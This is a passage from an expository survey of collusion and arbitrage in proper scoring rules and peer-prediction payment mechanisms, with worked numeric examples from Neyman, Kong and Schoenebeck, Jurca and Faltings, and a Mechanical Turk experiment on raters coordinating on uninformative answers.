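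Experts who disagree can profit too. In the rain example, all three could report 100 percent and collect $15 in total if it rains and nothing if it does not. Even the expert who thinks rain less likely than not expects the group to gain:

| Expert's belief in rain | Expected group total, honest reports | Expected group total, all report 100% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | $5.04 | $6.00 |
| 50% | $5.34 | $7.50 |
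| 90% | $6.54 | $13.50 |

When b is negative, experts can gain by all reporting the opposite of what they believe. Neyman considers the case where b is just below zero and every expert is certain of the outcome. Three experts who are sure it will rain would each expect about $3 more if they all reported a zero chance of rain.

The coalition can make every member want to join by dividing its pay as it would under the plain quadratic rule, except that members now share losses as well as gains. In the rain example, each member receives $2.72 more than an honest report would have earned if it rains and $1.28 less if it stays dry. The first expert expects to gain 32 cents, the second 72 cents and the third $2.32. If it stays dry, though, the first two would have to pay a few cents of their own money to compensate the third, so the plan works only if members keep the agreement even when it loses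 them money.

### Does random pairing help?

Neyman's thesis leaves open whether any strictly proper rule for three or more experts is free of expected arbitrage. In September 2024, Edwards announced that two randomized mechanisms, Scoring Pairs and Scoring Rings, settled the question. Experts would not know in advance whose score would count against them, which was meant to prevent them from coordinating a profitable lie. Scoring Pairs pairs the experts at random and applies the two-expert rule within each pair.

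If the draw pairs two colluders with each other, their payments cancel and they gain nothing. The proof covers this case but not the one in which the draw separates them. Suppose two of four experts believe the chance of rain is 40 and 80 percent, respectively, and agree to report 60. Their combined quadratic score rises by 8 cents, from $1.60 to $1.68 if it rains and from $1.20 to $1.28 if it stays dry. If they are paired with outsiders, the rule subtracts the outsiders' scores, which their lie does not affect, so they keep the 8 cents. This happens with probability two-thirds, and otherwise they lose nothing. Scoring Pairs therefore allows even ordinary, riskless arbitrage.

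The random draw does not help because coalitions can still profit on average. Each expert is equally likely to face each of the others, so the average payment is the expert's own score minus the mean score of the others. With four experts, this is the competitive rule with stakes a third higher, and Chun and Shachter had already shown that coalitions can profit from that rule. A random ring, which subtracts the next expert's score from each expert's pay, gives the same average payments and so has the same problem. Edwards withdrew the paper on 25 November 2024, and no reason is listed on its public record. The question appears to be still open.

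A designer who can accept weaker incentives can still use the median rule of Freeman and colleagues, which is free of expected arbitrage. Suppose a coalition wants to raise the median. Any member whose belief is at or below the current median would expect the group to earn less, so all the members must believe something higher. Their honest reports are therefore already above the median, and moving them cannot raise it. The same argument applies to lowering the median. In the rain example, the median is 50 percent. The third expert would like it higher and the first would like it lower, but neither can move it the way they want.

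### Side payments and side bets

The third expert could still pay the first to raise their report. If the first reports 60 percent instead of 40, the median rises from 50 to 60. The third expert, who believes 90 percent, then expects to earn 7 cents more, while the first expects to earn 3 cents less. If the third pays the first 5 cents, both expect to gain 2 cents. This is not expected arbitrage, because that definition depends on what each member expects the coalition's total to be, and the first expert expects the total to fall.

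Neyman defines a still broader property, redistributional arbitrage, that covers such deals. A rule has it if the members of some coalition can agree on reports and on a way to divide their joint pay so that none expects less than from honest reporting and at least one expects more. Every rule with expected arbitrage also has redistributional arbitrage, because the coalition can use the profit-sharing plan described earlier. Neyman asks whether any strictly proper rule avoids redistributional arbitrage.

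As the definition stands, the answer is no, because the definition does not require anyone to lie. The experts who believe 40 and 90 percent could report honestly and make a private bet: the first pays the third 35 cents if it rains, and the third pays the first 65 cents if it does not. Each expects to win 25 cents, and no designer can prevent this by changing what the experts are paid. Requiring at least one false report would not fix the definition, since the experts could add a trivial lie and make the bet large enough to cover its cost. The question is meaningful only if the members' gain has to come from the false reports themselves, as it does when the third expert pays the first to move the median.

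## Paying for agreement when no answer can be checked

The rules in the last two sections work because the designer eventually sees whether it rained. When no outcome will settle the question, the simplest approach is to pay raters for agreeing, as the one-dollar matching rule does. Lehmann describes an early online game that rewarded agreement in order to label pictures. Two strangers saw the same image and scored points if they typed the same word. But a player does best by typing whatever the other player is likely to type. Lehmann gives the example of someone who recognises an Iberian lynx but enters "lynx", because few other people would know the species.

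The same thing can happen with only two possible answers if one is more common than the other. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, consider a product that is equally likely to be high or low quality. High quality pleases 85 percent of buyers and low quality pleases 45 percent. A disappointed buyer concludes that the quality is probably low, but still expects the next buyer to be pleased with probability 0.54. If a website pays for agreement, this buyer earns more by reporting a good experience.

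### Turning a report into a forecast

Miller and colleagues proposed paying each buyer for a forecast of another buyer's report, a method they called peer prediction. (Researchers now use the name for the whole family of rules that compare reports.) The buyer only reports "good" or "bad", and the designer, who knows the figures above, converts that report into the forecast an honest buyer with that experience would make. The forecast chance that another buyer will say "good" is 71 percent after a report of "good" and 54 percent after a report of "bad". The designer then picks another buyer, treats that buyer's report as the outcome, and pays for the forecast by a strictly proper scoring rule.

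Suppose the payment is 1 − 2(1 − p)² dollars, where p is the forecast probability of what the other buyer actually reported. This is the quadratic rule with doubled stakes, less a dollar. Honesty now pays better, even for a buyer who expects to be in the minority. A disappointed buyer expects 50 cents from reporting "bad" and only 44 from reporting "good".

In general, if the other rater is honest, the forecast the designer attaches to a rater's true signal matches what that rater believes about the other's report. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, any different forecast gives the rater a lower expected payment. Truthful reporting is therefore a strict Bayes-Nash equilibrium whenever different signals lead to different forecasts, and Miller and colleagues show that this condition fails only by coincidence.

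In the running example, two raters compare a left answer with a right one, and each expects the other to agree with probability 0.8. Under the same score, a rater receives 92 cents if the reports match and loses 28 cents if they differ. An honest rater expects 0.8 × 92 − 0.2 × 28 = 68 cents, and one who reports the opposite expects to lose 4 cents. Because raters choose left and right equally often here, peer prediction amounts to paying for agreement. A rater who answers without reading expects 32 cents, so reading and answering honestly adds 36 cents to the expected payment. If that isn't enough to compensate for the effort of reading, the designer can scale up all the payments without weakening the incentive to be honest.

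These forecasts require the designer to know the common prior. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating it from past ratings, and letting raters with unusual beliefs state them before they see the item. A rater may also have information beyond their own opinion of the item that helps predict what others will say. Miller and colleagues give the example of an economist on a review panel who knows enough computer science to guess what the computer scientists will think of a proposal. The economist may then report whatever brings the designer's forecast closer to that guess. Similarly, a rater who prefers the right-hand chatbot answer would be tempted to report the left one if it is longer and they know that colleagues favour long answers.

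### Uninformative equilibria

As under the one-dollar matching rule, the two raters can earn more by always saying "left", which now pays each of them 92 cents, than by reporting honestly, which pays 68 cents. Researchers call this an uninformative equilibrium because the reports do not depend on what the raters think.

With two raters and two answers, changing the payments cannot solve this. Suppose the raters' signals are positively correlated and a payment rule makes honesty an equilibrium. When the other rater says "left", the rule must pay at least as much for "left" as for "right", and the reverse when the other says "right". Some matching pair of reports therefore earns a rater the largest payment the rule offers. Two raters who always submit that pair receive this payment every time. Honest raters, who sometimes disagree, can earn at most the same.

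As one remedy for collusion, Miller and colleagues propose charging each rater the amount that another earns, so that payments always add up to zero and the raters cannot all gain. They leave open whether some raters could gain at the expense of the rest, which is possible in the running example. Suppose the designer scores rater 1 against rater 2, rater 2 against rater 3, and rater 3 against rater 1, and charges each rater the next one's score. Raters 1 and 2 together receive rater 1's score minus rater 3's. If both always say "left", rater 1 scores 92 cents, while an honest rater 3 averages 32. The pair therefore gains 60 cents on average, all of it from rater 3. Miller and colleagues also suggest drawing the comparisons at random after the reports are in, but with three raters, the only other way to arrange the comparisons in a ring gives the pair the same gain.

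In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, Yuqing Kong, Katrina Ligett and Grant Schoenebeck work out every equilibrium of peer prediction with two possible signals. There are always between seven and nine, and in each of them all the raters follow the same strategy. The running example has nine:

| What every rater does | How often two reports match | Average pay |
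| --- | --- | --- |
| Always says "left", or always says "right" | 100% | $0.92 |
| Tells the truth, or always reports the opposite | 80% | $0.68 |
| Reports "right" honestly but also says "right" for three in eight "left" signals, or follows one of three mirror images of this | 69% | $0.545 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 50% | $0.32 |

They then change the rule in two steps to make truthful reporting the best-paid equilibrium. First they choose the scoring rule so that truthful reporting earns more than any other equilibrium in which reports still depend on signals. This step works only if one signal is more common than the other, so it cannot help in the running example.

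The second step addresses the uninformative equilibria by fining a rater whenever all the other raters give the same answer. A rater's own answer doesn't affect this fine, so the fine changes how much raters earn in each equilibrium but not which equilibria exist. Suppose ten raters, when honest, each independently pick the better answer with probability 0.887, so any two agree 80 percent of the time. With a fine of 50 cents, raters who all say "left" every time always pay the fine and earn 42 cents each. Honest raters pay it only when the other nine agree, about a third of the time, and earn 51 cents each on average.

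With fewer raters, honest agreement is more common and the fine hurts honest people more. Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck estimate that at most 30 raters would be enough in a case where anywhere from 50 to 90 percent of people could give the more common answer.

### Asking for a prediction too

The designer often does not know the common prior. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, avoids the need for it by asking each respondent for both an answer and a prediction of how everyone else will answer. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the score for an answer as

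ln(actual share of people who gave the answer / geometric mean of the predicted shares).

An answer therefore scores well if it is more common than people predicted, even if few people gave it. A second score, also logarithmic, rewards accurate predictions.

In one of their illustrations, a survey asks people whether they have ever exaggerated their tax deductions. Suppose 30 percent say yes and predict that 28 percent of people will, while the other 70 percent say no and predict that 17 percent will say yes. The geometric mean of the predictions is 19.7 percent for "yes" and 79.5 percent for "no". "Yes" then scores ln(30/19.7) = 0.42, and "no" scores ln(70/79.5) = −0.13.

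People expect to earn more by answering honestly because they treat their own case as evidence about others. Someone who has exaggerated deductions thinks the practice is more common than others think it is, and so expects the average prediction to be too low. Someone who never has expects it to be too high. Both therefore expect their own true answer to be more common than the average prediction.

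The designer no longer needs to know the prior, but respondents must still share one. Strictly, a shared prior means that everyone with the same answer should make the same prediction, but Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that these predictions vary considerably in practice. The proof also needs a sample so large that no single response noticeably changes the totals.

If everyone answers "yes" and predicts that everyone will, the actual and predicted shares are both 100 percent and the answer scores ln 1 = 0. When the two scores have equal weight, all respondents' scores add up to zero, so an honest group also averages zero. A group that agrees beforehand on one answer therefore does no worse than an honest group, and its members don't have to think about the question.

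If the designer gives predictions less weight, honest respondents average more than zero, but so can colluders. Suppose everyone says "yes" and predicts that only 1 percent will. Each answer scores ln 100, or 4.6 points, and each prediction loses 4.6 points times its weight. At half weight, each respondent nets 2.3 points, while honest raters in a large group with the beliefs of the running example would average about 0.07. The plan is not an equilibrium, since any member would gain by predicting honestly, but if all members kept to it, they would score far more than if they were all honest.

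### Why truth cannot always beat swapped labels

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, proved that no rule that works without knowledge of the prior can always pay more for truth-telling than for every other equilibrium. The obstacle is that reporters can agree to swap the labels, so that everyone who prefers the left answer says "right" and vice versa.

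Consider two groups of raters that are mirror images of each other. Raters in the first group prefer the left answer 70 percent of the time, and raters in the second prefer the right answer 70 percent of the time. If the second group swaps labels, its reports look exactly like honest reports from the first, so a designer who does not know which group is answering must pay the same for both. Likewise, swapped reports from the first group must earn the same as honest reports from the second.

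Now suppose honesty earned strictly more than swapping in both groups. Then:

- Honesty in the first group would earn more than swapping in the first group, which earns the same as honesty in the second.
- Honesty in the second group would earn more than swapping in the second group, which earns the same as honesty in the first.

Honesty in each group would have to earn more than honesty in the other, which is impossible. Kong and Schoenebeck prove this for any number of signals and any way of relabelling them. Their proof also covers rules that ask for predictions or other information in addition to an answer.

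A designer who knows the prior can sometimes pay raters more for telling the truth than for reversing it, as Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck do when one signal is more common. In the running example, the two groups are the same, so any payment rule that uses only the raters' reports must pay equally for both, whatever the designer knows about the prior.

Kong and Schoenebeck consider relabelling unnatural and risky because it needs extreme coordination. With only two possible answers, though, raters need to agree on just one rule, "say the opposite of what you think". Swapped reports carry the same information as truthful ones, so a designer who discovered the swap could undo it, and a few items with known answers would probably reveal it. Until the swap was discovered, a firm would train its model toward the answers that raters like less.

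### Rewarding disagreement

Since nothing can rule out relabelling, Kong and Schoenebeck tried to make honesty earn more than everything else. Their Disagreement Mechanism asks each rater for an answer and a prediction of a random peer's answer. It pays for accurate predictions and charges a rater who gives the same answer as the peer but a different prediction. Under a common prior, raters with the same signal must make the same prediction. A rater who sees "right" but reports "left" must therefore either predict inaccurately or make a prediction that differs from those of the honest "left" raters.

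These payments make truth-telling an equilibrium, but they also reward raters who all agree to say "left". Kong and Schoenebeck therefore divide the raters into two groups and charge each group what the other earns, so the payments add up to zero. They also give each rater a bonus that depends only on two other raters' answers and predictions. If those two gave different answers, the bonus is the distance between their predictions, which is the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. If they gave the same answer but different predictions, the bonus is negative.

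In the running example, honest raters predict 80 percent "left" or 20 percent "left", and the distance between these predictions is 0.4. Two honest raters disagree a fifth of the time, so the average bonus is 8 cents if the amounts are in dollars. If everyone says "left" and predicts that everyone will, the bonus is zero. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that raters earn strictly more by all being honest than in any other equilibrium where they all follow the same strategy, except relabelling, which earns them the same.

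Raters who take different roles can earn more than honest ones, as Kong and Schoenebeck acknowledge. For example, four raters could split into two pairs. In each pair, one rater always says "left" and predicts "right" with certainty, while the other always says "right" and predicts "left" with certainty. All four predictions come true, and no rater gains by changing strategy alone. Two raters picked at random from the four give different answers two-thirds of the time, and when they do, the distance between their predictions is 2. Each rater's bonus therefore averages $1.33 rather than 8 cents.

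This trick works less well in bigger groups, where each rater's peer could be any of many people and the predictions all move toward 50 percent. The proof shows that no equilibrium pays a rater more than about 11/√n dollars above what honesty pays, where n is the number of raters. That limit is very loose for the small bonus in the running example, since it falls below 8 cents only with about 20,000 raters.

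### Choosing an equilibrium and resisting a coalition

All these results compare equilibria. They assume that raters will settle on a pattern of reporting from which no individual wants to depart, and the payments are meant to make the honest pattern the best paid. A coalition that can enforce an agreement among its members has more choices, because its plan does not have to be an equilibrium.

Under the Disagreement Mechanism, half of a large coalition could always say "left" and predict "left" with certainty, while the other half always said "right" and predicted "right" with certainty. Each member would earn more by predicting an even split, so this is not an equilibrium. But if everyone keeps to the plan, the average bonus is about a dollar and does not fall as the group grows.

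The fine for unanimous answers has a similar weakness. With ten raters and a 50-cent fine, honest raters earn 51 cents each. If nine say "left" and one says "right", the nine avoid the fine and earn 79 cents each, while the tenth loses 78 cents. The average is 63 cents, more than honest raters earn. The tenth rater would do better to say "left" too, so somebody has to compensate them, or the raters have to take turns dissenting over ten items.

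A coalition may also include only some of the raters, like the pair that took 60 cents from an honest third rater. Jurca and Faltings studied the separate problem of designing payments against a coalition of a chosen size.

### What paid players did

Defenders of Miller and colleagues could still hope that people would choose the honest equilibrium, either because honesty is the obvious choice or because they could not communicate. Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this in *Trick or Treat* in 2014 with nearly 2,000 American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The players imagined themselves as children visiting a house on Halloween. The house was equally likely to be one of two types. One type gave out M&M's 20 percent of the time and the other 70 percent, and both gave out gummy bears otherwise. Each player privately received one sweet and reported its kind to a clown, who paid according to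 the players' reports.

Groups of three or four stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds. Players could not talk, but they could see a summary of what the others had claimed in earlier rounds. They received a dollar for taking part, plus their average pay per round. Gao and colleagues tried four payment rules, all of which made honesty an equilibrium:

| Rule | Expected pay if all are honest | Pay if all give the same answer | Games that had settled by the end |
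| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 players, matching on "M&M's" pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46% on "M&M's", at most 5% on honesty |
| 3 players, either match pays the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on "gummy bears", under 4% on honesty |
| 4 players, unanimity is not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5% on a three-to-one split, none on honesty |
| 4 players, unanimity pays badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% on "M&M's", none on honesty |

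Under the first rule, a third of the players claimed M&M's throughout, and another third switched to that answer during the game. Average pay rose to $1.13, well above what players would have earned by answering honestly. Gao and colleagues expected the second rule to make coordination harder, since neither answer paid more. But players noticed that gummy bears were slightly more common and settled on that answer.

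The last two rules stopped players from all giving the same answer, but did not make them honest. Under the third rule, more than half of the players used a strategy close to random guessing. Under the fourth, players averaged 57 cents, a little more than they would have earned by answering honestly. They could have earned much more by taking turns giving the minority answer. If three players claim M&M's and one claims gummy bears, the three receive $1.50 each and the other player receives 10 cents, for an average of $1.15.

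Gao and colleagues also had 411 people play alone for a flat 90 cents a round, and two-thirds of them were honest in every round. Besides being paid differently, these players had no partners to watch or match, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of payment. The task also took almost no effort. A player who had seen the sweet could report it as easily as anything else, so players on a flat fee saved no effort by lying. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may be better suited to tasks in which honesty takes more work.

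Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck add that the players saw only the payments, and nobody told them that honesty was an equilibrium. A real surveyor would encourage people to be honest, whereas the tutorial stressed that players could claim either sweet and that the clown could not check. The fixed groups also gave players many rounds to learn each other's habits, and Gao and colleagues proposed that future work reshuffle the groups every round.

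These objections make the experiment a poor guide to how often ordinary raters would lie. It is better evidence that strangers can find a profitable uninformative equilibrium without communicating. Harder tasks, such as comparing two long chatbot replies, could make that equilibrium more attractive, since raters who always choose the left one also avoid the reading.

### Experiments with less room to collude

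Other tests have had better results. Weaver and Prelec asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, a third of which were invented. One group's $25 prizes went to the third of participants with the highest Bayesian Truth Serum scores, while the other group's went to a random third. Some people in each group also received 10 cents for every item they claimed to know. Those paid by score claimed to recognise fewer invented items and about as many real ones, even when exaggerating earned them the extra 10 cents. Part of the effect may have come from the instructions, which told them that honest answers would score higher. But in another of their experiments, people claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on even though nobody had explained the scoring.

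Lehmann describes a later study by Karger and colleagues, in which 1,284 people recruited online made forecasts. Some participants learned that they would earn most by predicting the forecasts of a separate team with excellent track records. These participants made significantly more accurate forecasts than those who had no such incentive.

Participants in these studies had little opportunity to collude. Weaver and Prelec calculated the scores in the first experiment from the answers of people in earlier sessions, so participants could not raise their pay by agreeing with others in the room. Karger's participants could not influence the expert team. Lehmann notes that this differs from the original idea of dividing participants into groups that predict each other.

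*Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014) compared peer prediction with prediction markets on a public polling platform and found that they performed similarly. But Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms in 2025 and judged the evidence that they make people more truthful too sparse and weak to recommend them yet. The main reason is that most are hard to explain, and people who do not understand how their answers affect their pay will not respond to the incentive. Colluders need to understand much less; Gao's players only had to notice that they earned more when they all said "M&M's".

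## Payments computed against coalitions of a given size

As the first section showed, when pay depends only on reports, raters who all collude and share their pay can always submit the set of reports that earns the largest total. If reporting some combination of signals honestly would earn less, the raters would lie whenever they received those signals. Since any combination can occur, honesty always earns at least as much as lying only if every set of reports earns the same total, in which case honesty never earns more than lying.

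A constant total also lets smaller coalitions take money from outsiders. Suppose everyone except one rater colludes. The coalition receives whatever the outsider does not, so it gains from any plan that lowers the outsider's pay. If the outsider has a strict incentive to be honest, the coalition can always do this by submitting the opinions its members formed about some other item. The outsider's honest report is then unrelated to theirs, and on average it earns what it would if the others had been honest and the outsider had reported on the wrong item. This must be less than the outsider would earn if everyone were honest about the right item.

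In the previous section, three raters sat in a ring and each paid the next one's score. If two of them submit opinions about a different item, the honest third rater loses 36 cents on average, which the pair gains. With only two raters, the coalition is a single person, so a rule whose payments always add up to the same total cannot give both raters a strict reason to be honest.

### Treating the payments as unknowns

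Any guarantee therefore depends on assumptions about who colludes and how. In *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments* (2007) and, at greater length, in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, Jurca and Faltings express these assumptions as constraints and compute the cheapest payments that satisfy them.

Their example is a website where clients say whether a plumber's work was good or bad. Everyone believes that the plumber is competent with probability 0.8. A competent plumber satisfies 90 percent of clients and an incompetent one 15 percent. If the website collects four reports, a client can work out how many of the other three were probably satisfied:

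| Client's own experience | None of the others satisfied | One | Two | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good work | 2.6% | 3.9% | 23.6% | 70.0% |
| Bad work | 41.8% | 23.0% | 11.7% | 23.6% |

Let gₙ be the pay for saying "good" when n of the other three say "good", and bₙ the pay for saying "bad". These eight amounts are the unknowns. None can be negative, because most websites cannot fine their users. If honesty has to pay at least a dollar more than lying, the constraints are:

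0.026(g₀ − b₀) + 0.039(g₁ − b₁) + 0.236(g₂ − b₂) + 0.700(g₃ − b₃) ≥ 1

0.418(b₀ − g₀) + 0.230(b₁ − g₁) + 0.117(b₂ − g₂) + 0.236(b₃ − g₃) ≥ 1

The first is for satisfied clients and the second for dissatisfied ones. The computer minimizes the average payment to an honest client. Everything is linear in the unknowns, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

The cheapest solution pays clients only when all four reports agree. Four reports of "bad" earn each client $3.27, four reports of "good" earn $1.55, and an honest client averages $1.15. Rewarding unanimity is cheap because its probability depends so much on the client's own experience. The other three clients are 16 times as likely to all be dissatisfied if the client is dissatisfied too. But rewarding only unanimity also makes collusion easy, since four clients who always say "bad" nearly triple their pay.

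Jurca and Faltings therefore require that the fourth client earn more by disagreeing when the other three all say "good" (b₃ > g₃) or all say "bad" (g₀ > b₀). They also require that, if everyone else reports the opposite of the truth, a client prefer to be honest after at least one of the two experiences, good or bad.

These constraints can be met only with at least four reports. To reward honest reporting, the mechanism must pay more for "bad" at some number of "good" reports from the other clients, and more for "good" at some higher number. The constraints against unanimity prevent the lower number from being zero and the higher number from being the maximum. With three other clients, the lower number can be one and the higher number two. With two other clients, the only number left is one, but the designer needs two different numbers.

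The new solution pays clients who agree with exactly two of the other three, giving $12.37 for a "bad" report and $6.29 for a "good" one. It also pays a token amount to anyone who contradicts the other three when they are unanimous. An honest report now costs $1.82 on average. Most of the increase comes from the constraint against reversed reports. Without it, payments of $7.11 and $5.42 would be enough, and the average would be $1.37.

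The designer can save money by allowing other equilibria, as long as none of them pays reporters more than honest reporting does. This lowers the average cost to $1.30.

| What all four clients do | Cheapest truthful payments | No equilibrium pays more than honesty | Honesty is the only equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tell the truth | $1.15 | $1.30 | $1.82 |
| Always say "good" | $1.55 | Just under $1.30 | $0 |
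| Always say "bad" | $3.27 | Just under $1.30 | $0 |
| Report the opposite | $1.88 | $1.69 | $2.55 |

In every column, clients earn more if they all reverse their reports than if they are all honest. In the last two columns, reversing is not an equilibrium, because a dissatisfied client would earn more by telling the truth when the others lie. But the constraint doesn't specify how much more, and minimizing the payments reduces the difference to almost zero, so four clients who agreed to reverse their reports would have practically no reason to break the agreement.

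"Only equilibrium" also leaves out random answers, which Jurca and Faltings ignore because they think people are unlikely to use them. If each client says "good" with probability 0.66, whatever the plumber did, then under the payments in the last column no client can gain by being the only one to change strategy, and each earns $2.80. The modified rule of Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck in the previous section takes random answers into account.

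### Which coalitions the payments can resist

Jurca and Faltings vary how many clients collude, whether they all follow the same strategy, and whether they share money. They skip coalitions that share money but follow a single strategy, because anyone who can move money between accounts can also give those accounts different instructions. The last column below shows their payments applied to the plumber.

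| Who colludes | Side payments | What the payments can achieve | Honest reports needed | Average cost of an honest report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone, with one strategy | No | Honesty is the only non-random equilibrium | None | $1.82 |
| Everyone, in different roles | No | No other non-random equilibrium is better for every member | None | $1.82 |
| Some, in different roles | No | Honesty is best whatever the other colluders report | At least half | $1.25 if two of four collude |
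| One owner of several accounts | Yes | The owner earns most by reporting the true number of good experiences | One | $4.95 for three accounts of six, over $1,000 for five |
| Everyone | Yes | Nothing | | |

When each client can follow a different strategy, honesty can never be the only equilibrium. The proof starts from a number of "good" reports by other clients at which a client earns more by saying "good" than "bad". Suppose that many clients plus one always say "good", and the rest always say "bad". Those saying "good" have no reason to switch. If a client saying "bad" would earn more by saying "good", that client switches, and the check is repeated. The process ends either at a stable split or with everyone saying "good", and both are equilibria in which nobody's report depends on the plumber.

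The designer can still arrange for at least one member to lose in any such equilibrium, and hope that this person refuses to join. Refusal is less likely if the same people rate many items, because they can take turns losing. In the plumber example, if three clients say "bad" and one says "good", the three receive $12.37 each and the fourth gets nothing. If they rotated these roles over several plumbers, they would average $9.28 a report, about five times what they would earn by reporting honestly.

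All this assumes that colluders agree on their plan before the plumber arrives. If they compare experiences afterwards, even ordinary truthfulness fails. A client who knows that exactly two of the others will say "good" knows what each answer pays. Those amounts are the same whether the work was good or bad, so no payments can make honesty strictly better in both cases.

### When enough of the others are honest

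Ordinary peer prediction already resists coalitions up to a certain size. Han and colleagues calculate that size exactly for their example of 100 workers, in which each worker's pay is an average over comparisons with the other 99. A worker with a low signal who reports "high" expects to lose 0.32 per comparison with an honest worker. A "high" report earns 1.20 more against another "high" than against a "low". A coalition of k workers who always report "high" therefore gains only if

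k > 1 + 99 × 0.32 / 1.20 = 27.4.

A coalition therefore needs at least 28 workers to profit. The proof shows that no plan raises the average pay of 27 or fewer, so side payments would not help them, provided they settle the plan in advance and do not share signals. Colluders would need 45 members if they refuse any plan that could leave them worse off after seeing their signals. Under the logarithmic rule, the largest coalition that cannot profit has 28 workers instead of 27.

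Computed payments can offer a stronger guarantee, that each colluder does best by being honest whatever the other colluders report. Jurca and Faltings prove that this is impossible once more than half of the reporters collude. Their proof can be illustrated with two cases. In the first, you saw good work, but the other colluders submit as many "good" reports as honest outsiders typically would if you had seen bad work. In the second, you saw bad work, and the other colluders imitate outsiders after good work. The total number of "good" reports from everyone else follows the same distribution in both cases, so the same answer is best for you in both, and in one of them it is a lie. This requires the other colluders to submit at least as many reports as the honest outsiders do, which they can if the coalition is a majority.

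In the plumber example, payments can deter a coalition of exactly half the reporters. The designer pays $1.58 for a report of "bad" if none of the other three reporters says "good", and $3.58 if one does. A report of "good" earns $2.20 if two of the others also say "good", and 94 cents if all three do. Each of two colluders expects a dollar more from honesty than from lying, whatever the other colluder says. The average cost is $1.25, only 10 cents more than with no protection against collusion. Jurca and Faltings found payments that resisted the largest possible minority, or exactly half, in more than 95 percent of 5,000 randomly generated problems with 5 to 25 reports. The cost barely rose until about a third of reporters colluded, and then grew exponentially.

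The guarantee does not cover colluders who share both money and signals. Suppose one of two colluding clients saw good work and the other saw bad work. Honest reports would earn them $2.03 in total, but they expect $2.05 if both report "bad". The client who saw good work loses 31 cents and the other gains 32, so a side payment can leave both better off than if they had been honest.

Jurca and Faltings also state that, with four reports, one honest client is enough to make honesty the colluders' only equilibrium. The plumber example, with its payments of $12.37 and $6.29, contradicts this. If three colluders always say "bad", each collects $12.37 for agreeing with all but one of the others whenever the honest fourth client says "good", which happens three-quarters of the time. They average $9.28 each, and any who switched to "good" would earn almost nothing. The honest client gives the dissenting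 report that members of a full coalition would have to take turns giving. In simulations of this case for coalitions that follow a single strategy, Jurca and Faltings always found payments that left honesty as the only non-random equilibrium, but they have no proof that such payments always exist.

Some forms of collusion have no threshold size. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) considers a coalition of reporters, such as sensors, who estimate a quantity and all add the same bias. The shared bias brings the members' estimates no closer to each other and moves them away from the outsiders' estimates, so every coalition short of the whole group pays a penalty. The penalty shrinks as the coalition grows and disappears when everyone joins. It deters colluders only if it exceeds what they would gain from the biased estimate.

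### One owner of many accounts

Someone who controls several accounts cares only about their total pay, so the payments must now give an owner with c good experiences the highest total for submitting exactly c "good" reports. It does not matter which account submits which report, because the designer still learns how many experiences were good.

Jurca and Faltings show that one honest outsider is enough to elicit a truthful total of "good" reports, even from an owner who controls every other account. The designer treats this total as a forecast of the outsider's report, scores it by a proper scoring rule, and divides the score among the accounts. This is peer prediction with the whole coalition as a single rater. It tolerates a larger coalition than the one-half limit allows because individual accounts may lie as long as the total is right.

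This method can be extremely expensive. In the plumber example, payments computed against an owner of three of the six accounts go up to $45.54, and an honest report costs $4.95 on average. Against an owner of five, the average is well over $1,000 to give honesty a one-dollar advantage. In simulations, the cost grew exponentially once the owner controlled more than half of the accounts.

Payments designed for one coalition size may also fail for smaller ones. Jurca and Faltings acknowledge this but expect it not to matter in practice. In their own example it matters a great deal. Under the payments that deter an owner of three accounts, a client with only one account does better by lying:

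| Client's experience | Expected pay for honesty | Expected pay for lying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good work | $3.72 | $7.41 |
| Bad work | $8.65 | $22.22 |

An account that lies earns more but reduces the pay of the others. Someone who owns three accounts bears part of that loss, while a client with one account bears none of it. The calculation assumes that outsiders are honest, but these payments would give them a reason to lie. To avoid this, the designer would have to add constraints for single clients and for every smaller coalition.

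### What the designer has to know

These calculations assume a common prior that the designer knows, as ordinary peer prediction does. Jurca and Faltings think this assumption is realistic for simple tasks such as spotting a face in a photograph, where most people would guess that about 98 percent of raters get it right. They expect much noisier estimates for questions such as whether a forum answer is helpful.

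Small errors about buyers' beliefs can make lying profitable because the cheapest truthful payments leave no margin. In *Robust Incentive-Compatible Feedback Payments* (2007), Jurca and Faltings give the example of a product that is good with probability 0.8. Good products satisfy 90 percent of buyers and bad ones 20 percent, and a false review can earn a buyer 5 percent of the price from someone else. The cheapest truthful scheme compares two reviews and pays 8.3 percent of the price if both are positive and 15 percent if both are negative. A disappointed buyer who had initially thought the product was good with probability 0.82 would expect 8.2 percent from an honest review and 8.7 percent from a false one, including the outside reward.

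Asking buyers to state their beliefs along with their reviews makes matters worse. The same buyer could claim to have believed that the product had only a 0.11 probability of being good, which changes the payments, and then leave a positive review. The buyer would earn 17.6 percent of the price, twice as much as by reporting both honestly. Miller and colleagues avoid the problem by collecting beliefs before the purchase, but Jurca and Faltings object that this slows sales and asks more of buyers.

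Their alternative is to require that honest reporting pay more than lying for every belief within a chosen distance of the designer's. In their simulations, allowing the probabilities to be off by up to 0.1 raised the average cost about tenfold, although their constraints were stricter than necessary. That calculation covers only buyers who act alone, and Jurca and Faltings say the method does not easily extend to collusion.

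## Paying for statistical dependence across many tasks

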